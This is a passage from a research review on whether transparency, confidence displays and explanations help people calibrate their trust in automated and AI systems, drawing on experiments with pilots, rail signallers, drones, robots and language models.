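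Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used law school admission questions, and found very little reliance loss but a large discrimination loss. They concluded that designers should use explanations to help people distinguish cases, instead of trying to adjust overall trust. Their main calculation inflates the discrimination loss because it gives the ideal decision-maker knowledge that no participant could have had, but they report that a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions.

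### What a sound test has to record

Henrique (2025) says in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* that there is no definitive and objective way to measure trust calibration. Many researchers use the same measurements for calibration as for appropriate reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes, for example, that researchers have linked the number of times people follow an AI's predictions to both.

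A sound test must record at least four things about each case: whether the system was right, how likely the user thought it was to be right before learning the outcome, what the user would have answered alone, and what the user finally did. The first two are enough to calculate the Brier score and its components. The other two help show whether better judgement led to better decisions. A comparison group must also judge the same outputs without the extra information about the system, because people may learn to recognise errors through practice alone.

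An experiment can collect most of this information and still test only overall calibration. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. Each person judged 15 cases, each shown with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the model. For each case, they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers compared trust with the accuracy of the whole system and of each set of 15 cases, along with other summary measures. They did not check whether trust was higher for correct predictions, although they knew the correct diagnoses. Average trust in the predictions was 70 out of 100, which did not differ significantly from the accuracy people had experienced. Someone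 who rated every prediction at 70 would have matched that accuracy just as well as someone who could spot the errors.

The three ratings also correlated very strongly with each other (0.87 to 0.93), so in this task, asking people how much they trusted a prediction was almost the same as asking how accurate they thought it was. That supports using probability judgements to measure trust in single outputs, though perhaps not in tasks where people have reason to doubt the developers' motives.

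The measures in *Learning to Trust* (2026) are closer to what a sound test needs. People saw an AI's stated confidence and judged whether its answer was correct. In the condition with standard confidence signals, the share of right answers they judged correct rose from 72% to 90% over the experiment, and the share of wrong answers they judged correct fell from 48% to 18%. An average could easily hide this large gain in discrimination. If the AI had been right half the time, the share of all answers judged correct would have fallen only from 60% to 54%. The researchers also grouped trials by the AI's stated confidence and compared its actual accuracy in each group with the share of answers people judged correct. This measure can show whether people interpret a confidence figure properly, but not whether they can distinguish right from wrong answers with the same figure.

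Comparing Brier scores between systems needs extra care because uncertainty differs. It is 0.09 for a system with 90% accuracy and 0.23 for one with 65%. A user who knows only each system's average accuracy will therefore get a much better (lower) score with the more accurate system, without any greater insight into its errors. In a medical example from Yates, one diagnostician scores 0.13 and another 0.23, but 10% of the first one's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of the second one's. Always stating the average risk would have earned scores of 0.09 and about 0.25, so the first diagnostician did worse than that simple rule and the second did slightly better.

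A test also has to include enough wrong outputs. A system that is right 95% of the time makes about one error in 20 cases, which is too few to show whether a user can recognise errors. The components of the Brier score are also unstable when there are many different trust ratings and few cases. If every rating occurs only once, each group contains a single case that is either right or wrong, so resolution looks perfect even for a user who answered at random. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over their 15 cases, but their attempts to model its change over time did not produce usable estimates.

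### Four steps from a display to a better decision

Lee and See warned that "the mere availability of information will not ensure appropriate trust". For transparency to improve decisions by calibrating trust, four things have to happen:

1. The user attends to the information.
2. The user understands it.
3. The user can tell from it when the system is likely to be wrong.
4. The user acts on that judgement.

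Trust can become calibrated after the first three steps, but decisions improve only after the fourth.

Users may not pay attention to information that is always on the screen. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, people could rely on the drone's automatic inspection or check the image themselves. An indicator always showed the reliability of the automatic inspection, which fell from 90% to 50% in bad weather. People who relied on it too much did not change their behaviour if they received no further prompt. Prompts given only when people relied on it too much, including a warning sign and a sound, did affect their choices. People may have stopped looking at the indicator, or they may have seen it without acting on it. They may also have treated the prompt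 as new advice, since one version told them that their choice "might not be a good idea".

People can fail to understand information because it is unfamiliar, ambiguous or too much to take in. Lebiere and colleagues point out that people may not know how to use a new kind of cue, or may misinterpret it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites an experiment in which people saw the steps of a language model's decision process. This made them more critical, but it also overloaded them and did not improve the performance of the human and AI together.

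If a display looks the same for right and wrong outputs, even people who understand it perfectly cannot use it to tell when the system is wrong. Suppose the transparent display in the example had picked 25 cases at random to mark as doubtful. The system would be right in about 80% of both the marked and unmarked cases, and resolution would be close to zero. A true explanation can be just as unhelpful, since "The storm will slow Kite down" may accompany both good and bad recommendations to send Heron.

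Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation derived from the case and the recommendation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has already seen both. They suggest showing people how the system's recommendations relate to the truth, instead of describing only how it makes decisions. Real users are not ideal reasoners, so an explanation may still help by drawing their attention to something they had overlooked, such as a storm. Lebiere and colleagues describe attacks that make a system less accurate without changing what its display shows. The cues people have learned to use then mislead them.

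People may also recognise a likely error and still accept the output because they are short of time or checking takes too much effort. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an experiment in which showing a model's confidence helped calibrate trust but was not enough to improve joint decisions. Sometimes accepting a doubtful output is the right decision. The user in the example should redo the doubtful cases because the system is right in 40% of them and the user would be right in 70%. If the user could get only 30% right, redoing them would give 77.5 expected successes, compared with 80 for accepting everything. Okamura and Yamada therefore count people as over-trusting a system only if they rely on it when they would do better alone.

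Transparency is likely to have a weak effect even if most users complete each step. If 80% of users complete each step after completing the ones before it, only 41% complete all four (0.8^4). An experiment that compares only final decisions cannot show where the others failed. Eye tracking can show whether users looked at the information, questions about the display can test whether they understood it, and a probability judgement for each case can show whether they recognised errors. If users do well on all three measures but their decisions still do not improve, either the problem is in the final step or they had no better alternative to the system's advice.

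### Asking users whether their trust is calibrated

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, instead asked people to judge their own calibration. The survey covered 342 AI users in South Korea, mainly students and people early in their careers. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated their agreement with statements about its explanations, its accuracy, their trust in it and their reliance on it. Three statements measured "trust calibration", meaning users' belief that their trust matched the system's performance and that they could judge when to trust it. Rehman did not measure how well any of the systems performed.

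Users who rated their calibration higher also tended to trust their system more (r = 0.63) and to report relying on it more (r = 0.60). Their calibration ratings correlated less strongly with how transparent (r = 0.39) and how explainable (r = 0.30) they found the system.

These results do not show calibration in either sense. A test of overall calibration would compare each user's trust with the system's accuracy, and a test of discrimination would compare trust in right and wrong outputs. A user who believed that a system with 60% accuracy was almost always right could strongly agree with all three statements. People's impressions of their own judgement can also be poor evidence of its quality. In a forecasting study that Yates reported, how much people said they knew about an event was barely related to how well their forecasts matched what happened.

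The strong correlation between trust and self-rated calibration is itself a reason for doubt. If five users of a system with 80% accuracy have trust levels of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, the gaps between trust and accuracy are 0.20, 0.10, 0, 0.10 and 0.20, so their trust does not correlate with their calibration. More trust goes with better calibration only among people who trust a system too little. Rehman acknowledges that people who trust a system may feel confident in that trust even when it is excessive, which would be a simpler explanation for the survey result.

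The wording of the questions probably strengthened the link with reliance, because one of the three calibration statements was "I rely on the system appropriately". Rehman recognises this problem, describes the measure as perceived calibration, and recommends that future studies compare trust with actual accuracy and record how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. The survey is therefore evidence about how sure people feel of their trust. Rehman did not record which type of system each person had in mind, so researchers cannot compare trust with accuracy afterwards.

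## Whether transparency raises trust

Many experiments on transparency test whether people who know more about a system's workings give it higher trust ratings, which is a simpler question than whether their trust fits the system's performance. The most useful experiments keep performance the same and vary what people see or hear about the system, so any difference in average trust should come from the information. In some experiments trust rose clearly, in some it rose slightly, and in others it differed only after the system did something unexpected.

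### Advice for students and airline pilots

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran one of the larger experiments, using the same kind of vehicle task and Recommender as Gegoff and colleagues. In it, 131 students completed 100 missions with each of two displays and had 25 seconds to decide on each mission. The Recommender was right 75% of the time with both displays. The plainer display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to travel time, fuel and risk of discovery. The fuller one also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each of these, and had bar charts showing the hazards it had factored in and how it had adjusted the figures for them. After each set of 100 missions, the students answered six questions about their trust.

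The fuller display raised students' trust only slightly (partial eta squared = 0.05). It had a much larger effect on how often they chose Plan A when it was the right choice (0.34). The display therefore seems to have affected their choices more than their opinion of the Recommender.

About half of the students also saw a label on each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they had learned in training meant 90% and 60%. The labels had no clear effect on average trust. Each appeared equally often, so they averaged 75%, the same figure that students without labels could learn from the feedback after every mission. The labels therefore gave students no reason to think better of the Recommender overall. But students did accept advice less readily when it was labelled "somewhat confident".

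The fuller display raised trust among students without the labels (d = 0.34), but had no clear effect on trust among those who had them. A direct test found no significant difference between the two groups in how much the display raised trust, so the results don't show that the labels cancelled the benefit. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, more transparency raised trust in two earlier experiments with this type of task, including the one by Gegoff and colleagues, but not in a third.

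In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues used a similar task and found that more transparency led to higher trust without increasing workload or response time. People played the operator of several types of uncrewed vehicle, advised by a software agent. As transparency increased, the agent gave its reasoning and then also stated what it was uncertain about. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which summarises two experiments with displays based on the three-level model, reports that trust rose with transparency "but only to a degree". Adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further.

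Professional pilots also responded to transparency in one small experiment. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016) asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground operators and divert aircraft that could not land at their planned destinations. Eleven of them had more than 10,000 hours of flying experience. A NASA program, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft. In the baseline condition, the pilots saw the recommendation with only basic facts, such as the runway's length and distance. In the second condition, they also saw the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, such as 55%. The third condition added the reasons for that figure, such as problems with the approach or landing. Each pilot handled 12 aircraft in each condition, and rated their trust in the planner on a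 seven-item scale after each condition.

Trust was lowest in the baseline condition and highest when the pilots saw the reasons. The test result corresponds to a partial eta squared of about 0.29, which is large by convention, but an estimate from 12 people is very imprecise. The pilots checked the weather broadcasts or approach charts behind the recommendation more than 60% of the time in the baseline condition, but only between 28% and 44% of the time in the other two. According to the paper's abstract, agreement with the planner also increased with transparency, but the test for this was not significant.

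It isn't clear how much the reasons contributed. Pilots checked the recommendations about as often when they saw the reasons as when they saw only the chance of landing. The trust test shows that the three conditions differed, but not that adding reasons to the chance of landing made a difference. Showing the chance of landing alone may have produced most of the effect.

### When the machine does something unexpected

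Transparency may matter most when a machine surprises its user. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) sent 82 people, mostly students, on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot. The robot led the way to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies, while the participant counted red and blue barrels that might be bombs. Participants first watched a video of the planned route, which crossed a river by a bridge, and then completed a training mission in which the robot followed it. On the actual mission, the robot turned off the route before the river came into view. Half of the participants had a silent robot. The others heard spoken updates in both missions, and at the turn they heard that the river had dried up and there was now a faster route.

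Participants rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a seven-point scale four times during each mission. During training, the updates made no difference to these ratings. Immediately after the unexpected turn, the average rating was 1.2 points higher among people who had heard the explanation, because trust fell among people with the silent robot and stayed about the same in the other group. Over the whole actual mission, the average was 5.1 with the updates and 4.3 without them (partial eta squared = 0.18).

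Mission failure reduced trust by a similar amount whether or not people had heard the explanation. At the end of the mission, half of each group learned that the new route had got them there two minutes early, and the other half learned that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. People who heard the explanation before a failed mission had also been misled, because the riverbed had not fully dried out, but the explanation kept their trust up until they found this out.

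A weakness of the experiment is that only the transparent robot talked, so the voice itself could have raised trust. Kox and colleagues point out that the robot's routine updates did not raise trust during training, so people probably do not simply prefer a talking robot. They may, however, find any announcement reassuring when a robot leaves the planned route. A third group, whose robot announced the turn without giving a reason, would have helped to show whether trust rose because of the reason or the announcement itself.

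Warning people about possible malfunctions may also protect trust. Kraus and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The more you know*, with 47 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway while they played Angry Birds. Beforehand, the high-transparency groups learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors and trigger an emergency safe mode. They also experienced a malfunction during practice. The low-transparency groups learned only that the car would switch to a safe mode if it malfunctioned. On the main drive, the car malfunctioned for about half the people in each condition. Average trust changed as follows.

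| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, low transparency | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, high transparency | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| No malfunction, low transparency | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| No malfunction, high transparency | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

(The groups without a malfunction gave their ratings at the same points in the drive.)

Trust fell and then recovered among people who did not know what could cause a malfunction, but it did not fall significantly among those who did. Average trust at the start of the drive did not differ significantly between people who received the warning (5.19) and those who did not (5.33).

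This evidence is weaker than it may appear. Kraus and colleagues tested for a dip in each group separately. They found a significant dip in a group of 11 people and a non-significant one in a group of 12, which does not show that the groups differed. The people with the warning had also experienced a malfunction in practice, which may have helped them more than the explanation did. Any protection was also brief, because by the end of the drive average trust was almost the same in both groups that had experienced the malfunction (5.96 and 5.90).

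Other research on errors is mixed. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites evidence that errors have little effect on trust when people already know a system's limitations. But the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes an experiment that also varied reliability, in which people lost confidence in a robot after it made errors even when they could see its reasoning.

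The cause of the surprise could explain some of this disagreement. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, distinguish between trust lost through a mistake and trust lost through a deliberate choice. Taking a short cut across a dry river is a choice, and a good reason can show that it was sensible. If a robot gets something wrong, its reasoning may explain the mistake without making the robot look more capable.

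### Trust among rail signallers

People in these experiments used a system for a few hours at most, whereas some professionals use the same one for years. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied British rail signallers with at least five years' experience of Automated Route Setting (ARS), which sets train routes according to the timetable and decides which train should go first when trains are late. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to judge when to intervene. A researcher watched each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded their activity every five seconds. Twenty-one signallers also rated their agreement with 19 statements, including "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS".

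The researchers analysed 19 of the questionnaires, grouping the signallers by how much they had intervened compared with others at the same workstation. The eight who intervened least were more likely than the five who intervened most to say that they trusted ARS and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They were also more likely to say that it gave explicit information about what it was going to do. The groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. Balfe and colleagues suggested that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence for trust in real safety-critical systems.

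These associations cannot show that transparency raises trust, because the researchers did not vary the information ARS gave signallers. Signallers who disagreed about how much information it gave were judging the same system. Understanding ARS may lead people to trust it, but people who trust it may also leave it running more often and learn how it behaves by watching. Good training could increase both trust and understanding, and someone who likes the system may agree with any favourable statement about it. The researchers compared both trust and understanding with how often signallers intervened, but not with each other, so their results don't show whether the signallers who understood ARS best also trusted it most.

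With so few signallers, some of the differences may also be due to chance. The researchers compared groups on 19 statements for each of three activities, making 57 comparisons. Nine were significant, when about three would be expected by chance alone. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation, intervened much more on one day than on the other, although trains ran smoothly both times. A single 90-minute visit may therefore not reliably show how someone usually works.

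Competence may still matter to signallers. They all agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions, so their answers on this point cannot explain why some of them intervene more than others.

### Why the results differ

The results may be mixed because the comparison groups started with different amounts of information, because the system made errors in only some experiments, or because some displays were easier to take in. The first explanation has the most support. The table compares what people knew without the extra transparency.

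| Experiment | What the comparison group had | What transparency added | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Training in the task, the weight of each factor and feedback after every mission | The Recommender's calculations | Small rise |
| Sadler and colleagues | A recommendation and basic facts, with weather data and charts on request | The chance of landing, then the reasons | Rise |
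| Kox and colleagues, training | A video of the route the robot then took | Spoken updates | No clear effect |
| Kox and colleagues, actual mission | The same video, which no longer matched the route | Spoken updates and a reason for the change | Higher after the turn |
| Kraus and colleagues | Notice that the car had a safe mode | The cause of malfunctions and practice with one | No initial effect, no clear dip after a malfunction |

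The two missions in the robot experiment are the most direct comparison, because the same people took part in both. In training, the video had already shown everyone where the robot would go, so they learned little from the spoken updates. On the actual mission, the video was out of date, and only the people who heard the explanation knew why. Kox and colleagues similarly argue that information provided before a task can reduce the need for communication during it.

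The comparison group may also help to explain why the Recommender's fuller display had such a small effect. All the students had practised choosing vehicles without its help, and feedback showed them whether it had been right on each mission, so after 100 missions they had good evidence about how far to trust it, whichever display they used. The pilots in the baseline condition saw much less on the screen, and the estimated effect of transparency was larger in their experiment. But they could look up all the information the planner had used, so what people see without searching may matter more than what is available to them. The two experiments also differed in many other ways, including the participants and the task.

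A proper test of this explanation would add the same reasons to several versions of one display, ranging from one that shows only a recommendation to one that also shows weights, forecasts and past results. If the comparison group is the cause, adding the reasons should raise trust most when the display shows only a recommendation. Designers should therefore be wary of applying results from very sparse displays to systems that already tell users a good deal.

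Errors are a less complete explanation. Sadler and colleagues did not plant any bad recommendations, and the planner always offered the best option it could find, yet transparency still raised trust. In the robot experiment, trust fell in the silent group before anyone knew whether the new route was a mistake, so an unexpected action was enough to lower it. The driving experiment included drives with and without a malfunction, so its design could test the effect of errors, but its groups were too small to give a clear answer.

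Transparency can also reveal errors that people would otherwise miss. In about a tenth of the cases where the Recommender gave the right advice, it had still overlooked a hazard or miscalculated its effect. Students could spot these harmless mistakes in the fuller display's bar charts, but with the plainer display they could see only that the advice was right. Seeing the mistakes may have limited trust in the fuller display, although Tatasciore and colleagues did not test this.

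The effect of ease of use on trust is harder to judge, because the extra information rarely made the work harder. Neither Mercado and colleagues nor Kox and colleagues found an increase in workload. With the Recommender's fuller display, students decided faster and reported less workload, but their trust rose only slightly.

The experiments with similar vehicle tasks do not settle the question either. The one in which transparency did not raise trust tested the effect of a second task, which may have left people less attention for the display. But trust rose in another that tested time pressure, which should also make information harder to absorb.

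Information about uncertainty could fail to raise trust because it is hard to interpret, or because it gives people a reason to doubt the advice. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing messages that are equally easy to understand but have different implications. If "The fog is clearing" raised trust and "The fog may get worse" did not, the bad news would probably be the cause.

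## Whether transparency makes trust fit performance

Information that casts doubt on a system's output can lower trust and still help people, as long as it appears when the output is likely to be wrong. To find out whether a display does this, researchers have to measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Suppose an aid is right 80 times in 100, and an explanation raises acceptance of its right advice from 80% to 90% and of its wrong advice from 50% to 60%. People then accept eight more right recommendations and two more wrong ones, so disuse falls and misuse rises. They benefit overall only because the aid is usually right, since they are no better at telling when it is wrong.

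### Early experiments with automated aids

Explaining a machine's mistakes can make people trust it more than they should. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to use an automated aid to help decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them. A general reason for errors does not show how often an aid makes them or on which slides, so it does not help people tell a good aid from a poor one.

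People may find a statement about errors reassuring. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who knew how often a target recognition system raised false alarms trusted it more than people who did not. They trusted a version that raised many false alarms about as much as one that raised few, which was reasonable because the two were equally reliable overall. But the disclosure raised trust whichever rate people were given, perhaps because they had expected worse.

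McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence. This second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse a first response to the ice that was not working. Because both groups knew something about the aid's performance, the experiment compared knowing its average reliability with having information about the current situation.

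An explanation can raise people's trust in an aid without changing how often they follow its wrong advice. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an explanation raised average trust in an aid from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.37). The aid was right 87% of the time. People followed it on 71% of the trials where it was wrong, and the explanation made no detectable difference to this rate.

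### Confidence and explanations in machine learning

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared confidence information and explanations in a system based on machine learning. In the study, 72 online workers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then received some information from an AI model and chose between their answer and the model's. Some workers saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

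When people could not see the model's confidence, they switched to its answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. When they could see it, they switched much more often if it was above 80%. The model's confidence matched its accuracy well, so showing it helped people rely on the model when it was likely to be right. However, their final answers were no more accurate. The cases in which the model was unsure were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one.

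In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence figure with a chart of how much each fact about the person, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the prediction. The chart did not make people switch more often when the model was more confident, though only nine people saw it, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The researchers suggested, plausibly, that the chart failed because marital status often appeared as the main reason for predicting a high income, and this seems a sensible reason whether the model is confident or not.

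Bansal and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with about 100 people in each condition. People judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the phrases that supported the answer. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone. For the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with confidence alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer.

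These averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, in the beer and law school tasks, less accurate when it was wrong. Poor explanations were probably not the cause, because a human wrote the law school explanations and argued convincingly for every option, including the wrong ones. When the AI was wrong about the book reviews, however, people who saw its explanation were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggested that seeing such obvious mistakes had taught people to be careful.

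The researchers also tried giving arguments for the AI's two most likely answers only when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI's doubtful answers less often, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they could not find the right answer themselves.

### What users make of a language model's answers

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, but they do not normally show a confidence level. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge such answers. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities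 the models gave to possible answers.

The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. Some of the models' information about their own errors therefore did not reach users.

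In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and whether it began with words such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of the model's confidence. People gave much lower ratings to answers that began with "I am not sure".

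In this experiment, the wording was unrelated to the models' actual confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflected confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match. In those ratings, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely, and distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better, than they did with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation, and people who used a system with wording that matched its confidence for an hour might learn to rely on the wording more, or to ignore it.

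Better judgement did not lead to better decisions here either. Participants answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answer, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched its confidence. Most of them knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Confidence information is more likely to improve decisions when users have knowledge the model lacks, or can pass doubtful cases to someone who has it.

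A system's stated confidence also has to be accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that commercial models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Users who took that confidence at face value would rely on the models too much for hard tasks and too little for the easiest ones. An inflated figure can still be useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a model's confidence is usually about 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, a user who sees the results can learn to treat 85% as a warning. Participants in *Learning to Trust* improved in this way with practice, but many users of language models never find out which answers were wrong.

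More recent work on explanations has not overturned the older results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence increased. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that was true of these questions, people would have done far better by accepting every answer, so disuse was the larger problem, and the explanations did not fix it. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to change it. The test statistics suggest a sample of only about 27, and the explanation always came last, when many people had probably made up their minds.

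### Persuasion and checking

These results support the view that explanations mainly persuade. A reason makes an answer look well thought out, and a system can produce an equally fluent reason for a wrong answer. People who lack the time or knowledge to check the reason accept the answer because it comes with one. On this view, better-written explanations make the problem worse because they make wrong answers more convincing too.

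Defenders of explanations can reply that a reason helps when it is easier to check than the answer. Suppose an aid reports that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97. A user can check this with one multiplication. If the aid reports that another number is prime because it tried every possible factor and none worked, checking the reason takes as long as solving the problem. Both reasons may be true, but only the first gives a busy user a practical way to catch a mistake.

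*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that provides evidence for both positions. The researchers gave 308 adults in the United States difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of them wrong. An answer could come with a paragraph of supporting details, three links to sources, both or neither. The paragraph gave reasons to believe the answer, but these may not be the reasons a model used to reach it.

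The table shows how often people accepted Theta's answers. The last two columns are calculated from these rates, and the 90% column assumes that people would treat a more accurate model the same way.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People's accuracy with a 50% accurate model | People's accuracy with a 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
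| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations without sources reduced disuse and increased misuse, as the persuasion view predicts. Sources without explanations reduced both. When people saw neither explanations nor sources, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

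The best design depends on how accurate the model is. When the model is right half the time, showing sources alone gives the best result. When it is right 90% of the time, adding an explanation to the sources raises people's accuracy from 69% to 74%, even though they accept more of the wrong answers. That could be acceptable for trivia questions but not for drug doses, where a single wrong answer can do more harm than many right ones do good.

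Some of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. The answer to the question about Brazil was "yes", but the explanation gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. This modestly supports the checking view, though most people still accepted the answer when the evidence against it was in the same paragraph. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not plant them, so the difference may partly reflect the questions.

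Sources also made people more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they did not, though those who chose to check may have been more careful to begin with. People spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when they did not, and Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount regardless of performance. The 16 people in a preliminary study, who thought aloud as they worked, opened sources much more often (64% against 26%). Low rates of checking in online experiments may therefore be due as much to the incentives as to the display.

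Explanations usually seem to persuade people, while whether they help people check answers depends on the task, the user and how hard errors are to find. A direct test would keep the supporting evidence the same and vary how easy it is to check. One group could see a link to a long document, and another could see the relevant sentence beside each claim. If easier checking helps, the second group should accept fewer wrong answers. If evidence mainly persuades, that group should accept more answers, both right and wrong.

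### Showing a cue only when reliance looks wrong

Okamura and Yamada's pothole experiment used an alternative to constant display, interrupting users only when they seemed to be relying on the system too much. Their method detects excessive trust from three probabilities: the chance that the drone's automatic inspection is right, the person's estimate of that chance, and the chance that the person would be right.

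The program inferred what people thought from their choices. It presented a cue if someone chose automatic inspection in bad weather and had also done so at at least one of the two previous checkpoints. One group never received a cue. The others received a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a written warning about their choice.

The written warning worked best. People who received it inspected 17% of the images themselves in good weather and 63% in bad weather. Without a cue, the share rose from 15% to 22%, which was not significant. In bad weather, the group with the written warning was also significantly better at telling roads with potholes from those without. It got 72% of inspections right, compared with 60% for the group without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the written warning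 did better than the other cues because it referred to the choice people had just made, so they knew what to reconsider.

Even the people given the written warning left more than a third of inspections to a drone that was right only half the time, while people inspecting by hand were right almost 90% of the time. Manual inspection was slower, and they had limited time. The researchers could also compare only small groups, of 18 to 29 people each, because 78 of the 194 people who started did not get far enough along the route.

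The cue depended on the weather and on people's choices, so it appeared equally for right and wrong results and could not show them which inspections were wrong. People learned from it to doubt the drone during a storm, which is useful when reliability changes with conditions but does not help them recognise an individual error. The program also relied on people doing better than the drone, which the experimenters could arrange by setting the drone's reliability and designing the images. Outside the laboratory, a system would have to estimate both its own accuracy and people's. If it could detect that its accuracy had fallen to 50%, it might do better to hand over the task.

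### Adjusting the display to trust and workload

A system could also change how much it shows according to the user's state. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a controller that estimates a person's trust and workload from their behaviour and then chooses a level of transparency. In their simulated missions, people searched 15 buildings, half of which contained gunmen. Before each search, a robot surveyed the building and recommended heavy or light armour, and the person chose which to wear. The robot's recommendation was right 70% of the time. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but wearing light armour added a 20-second penalty if gunmen were inside.

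At low transparency, the robot recommended armour and reported whether it had detected gunmen. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had picked up. High transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building, which people could examine for themselves.

The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when important facts are hidden. It works as follows.

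1. **Hidden states.** At any moment, the person's trust is either low or high, and so is their workload. The controller cannot observe either.
2. **Observations.** It can observe whether the person follows the recommendation and how long they take to decide. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow it 97.9% of the time and people with low trust 0.3% of the time. Decisions take about 0.7 seconds on average with low workload and 3 seconds with high workload.
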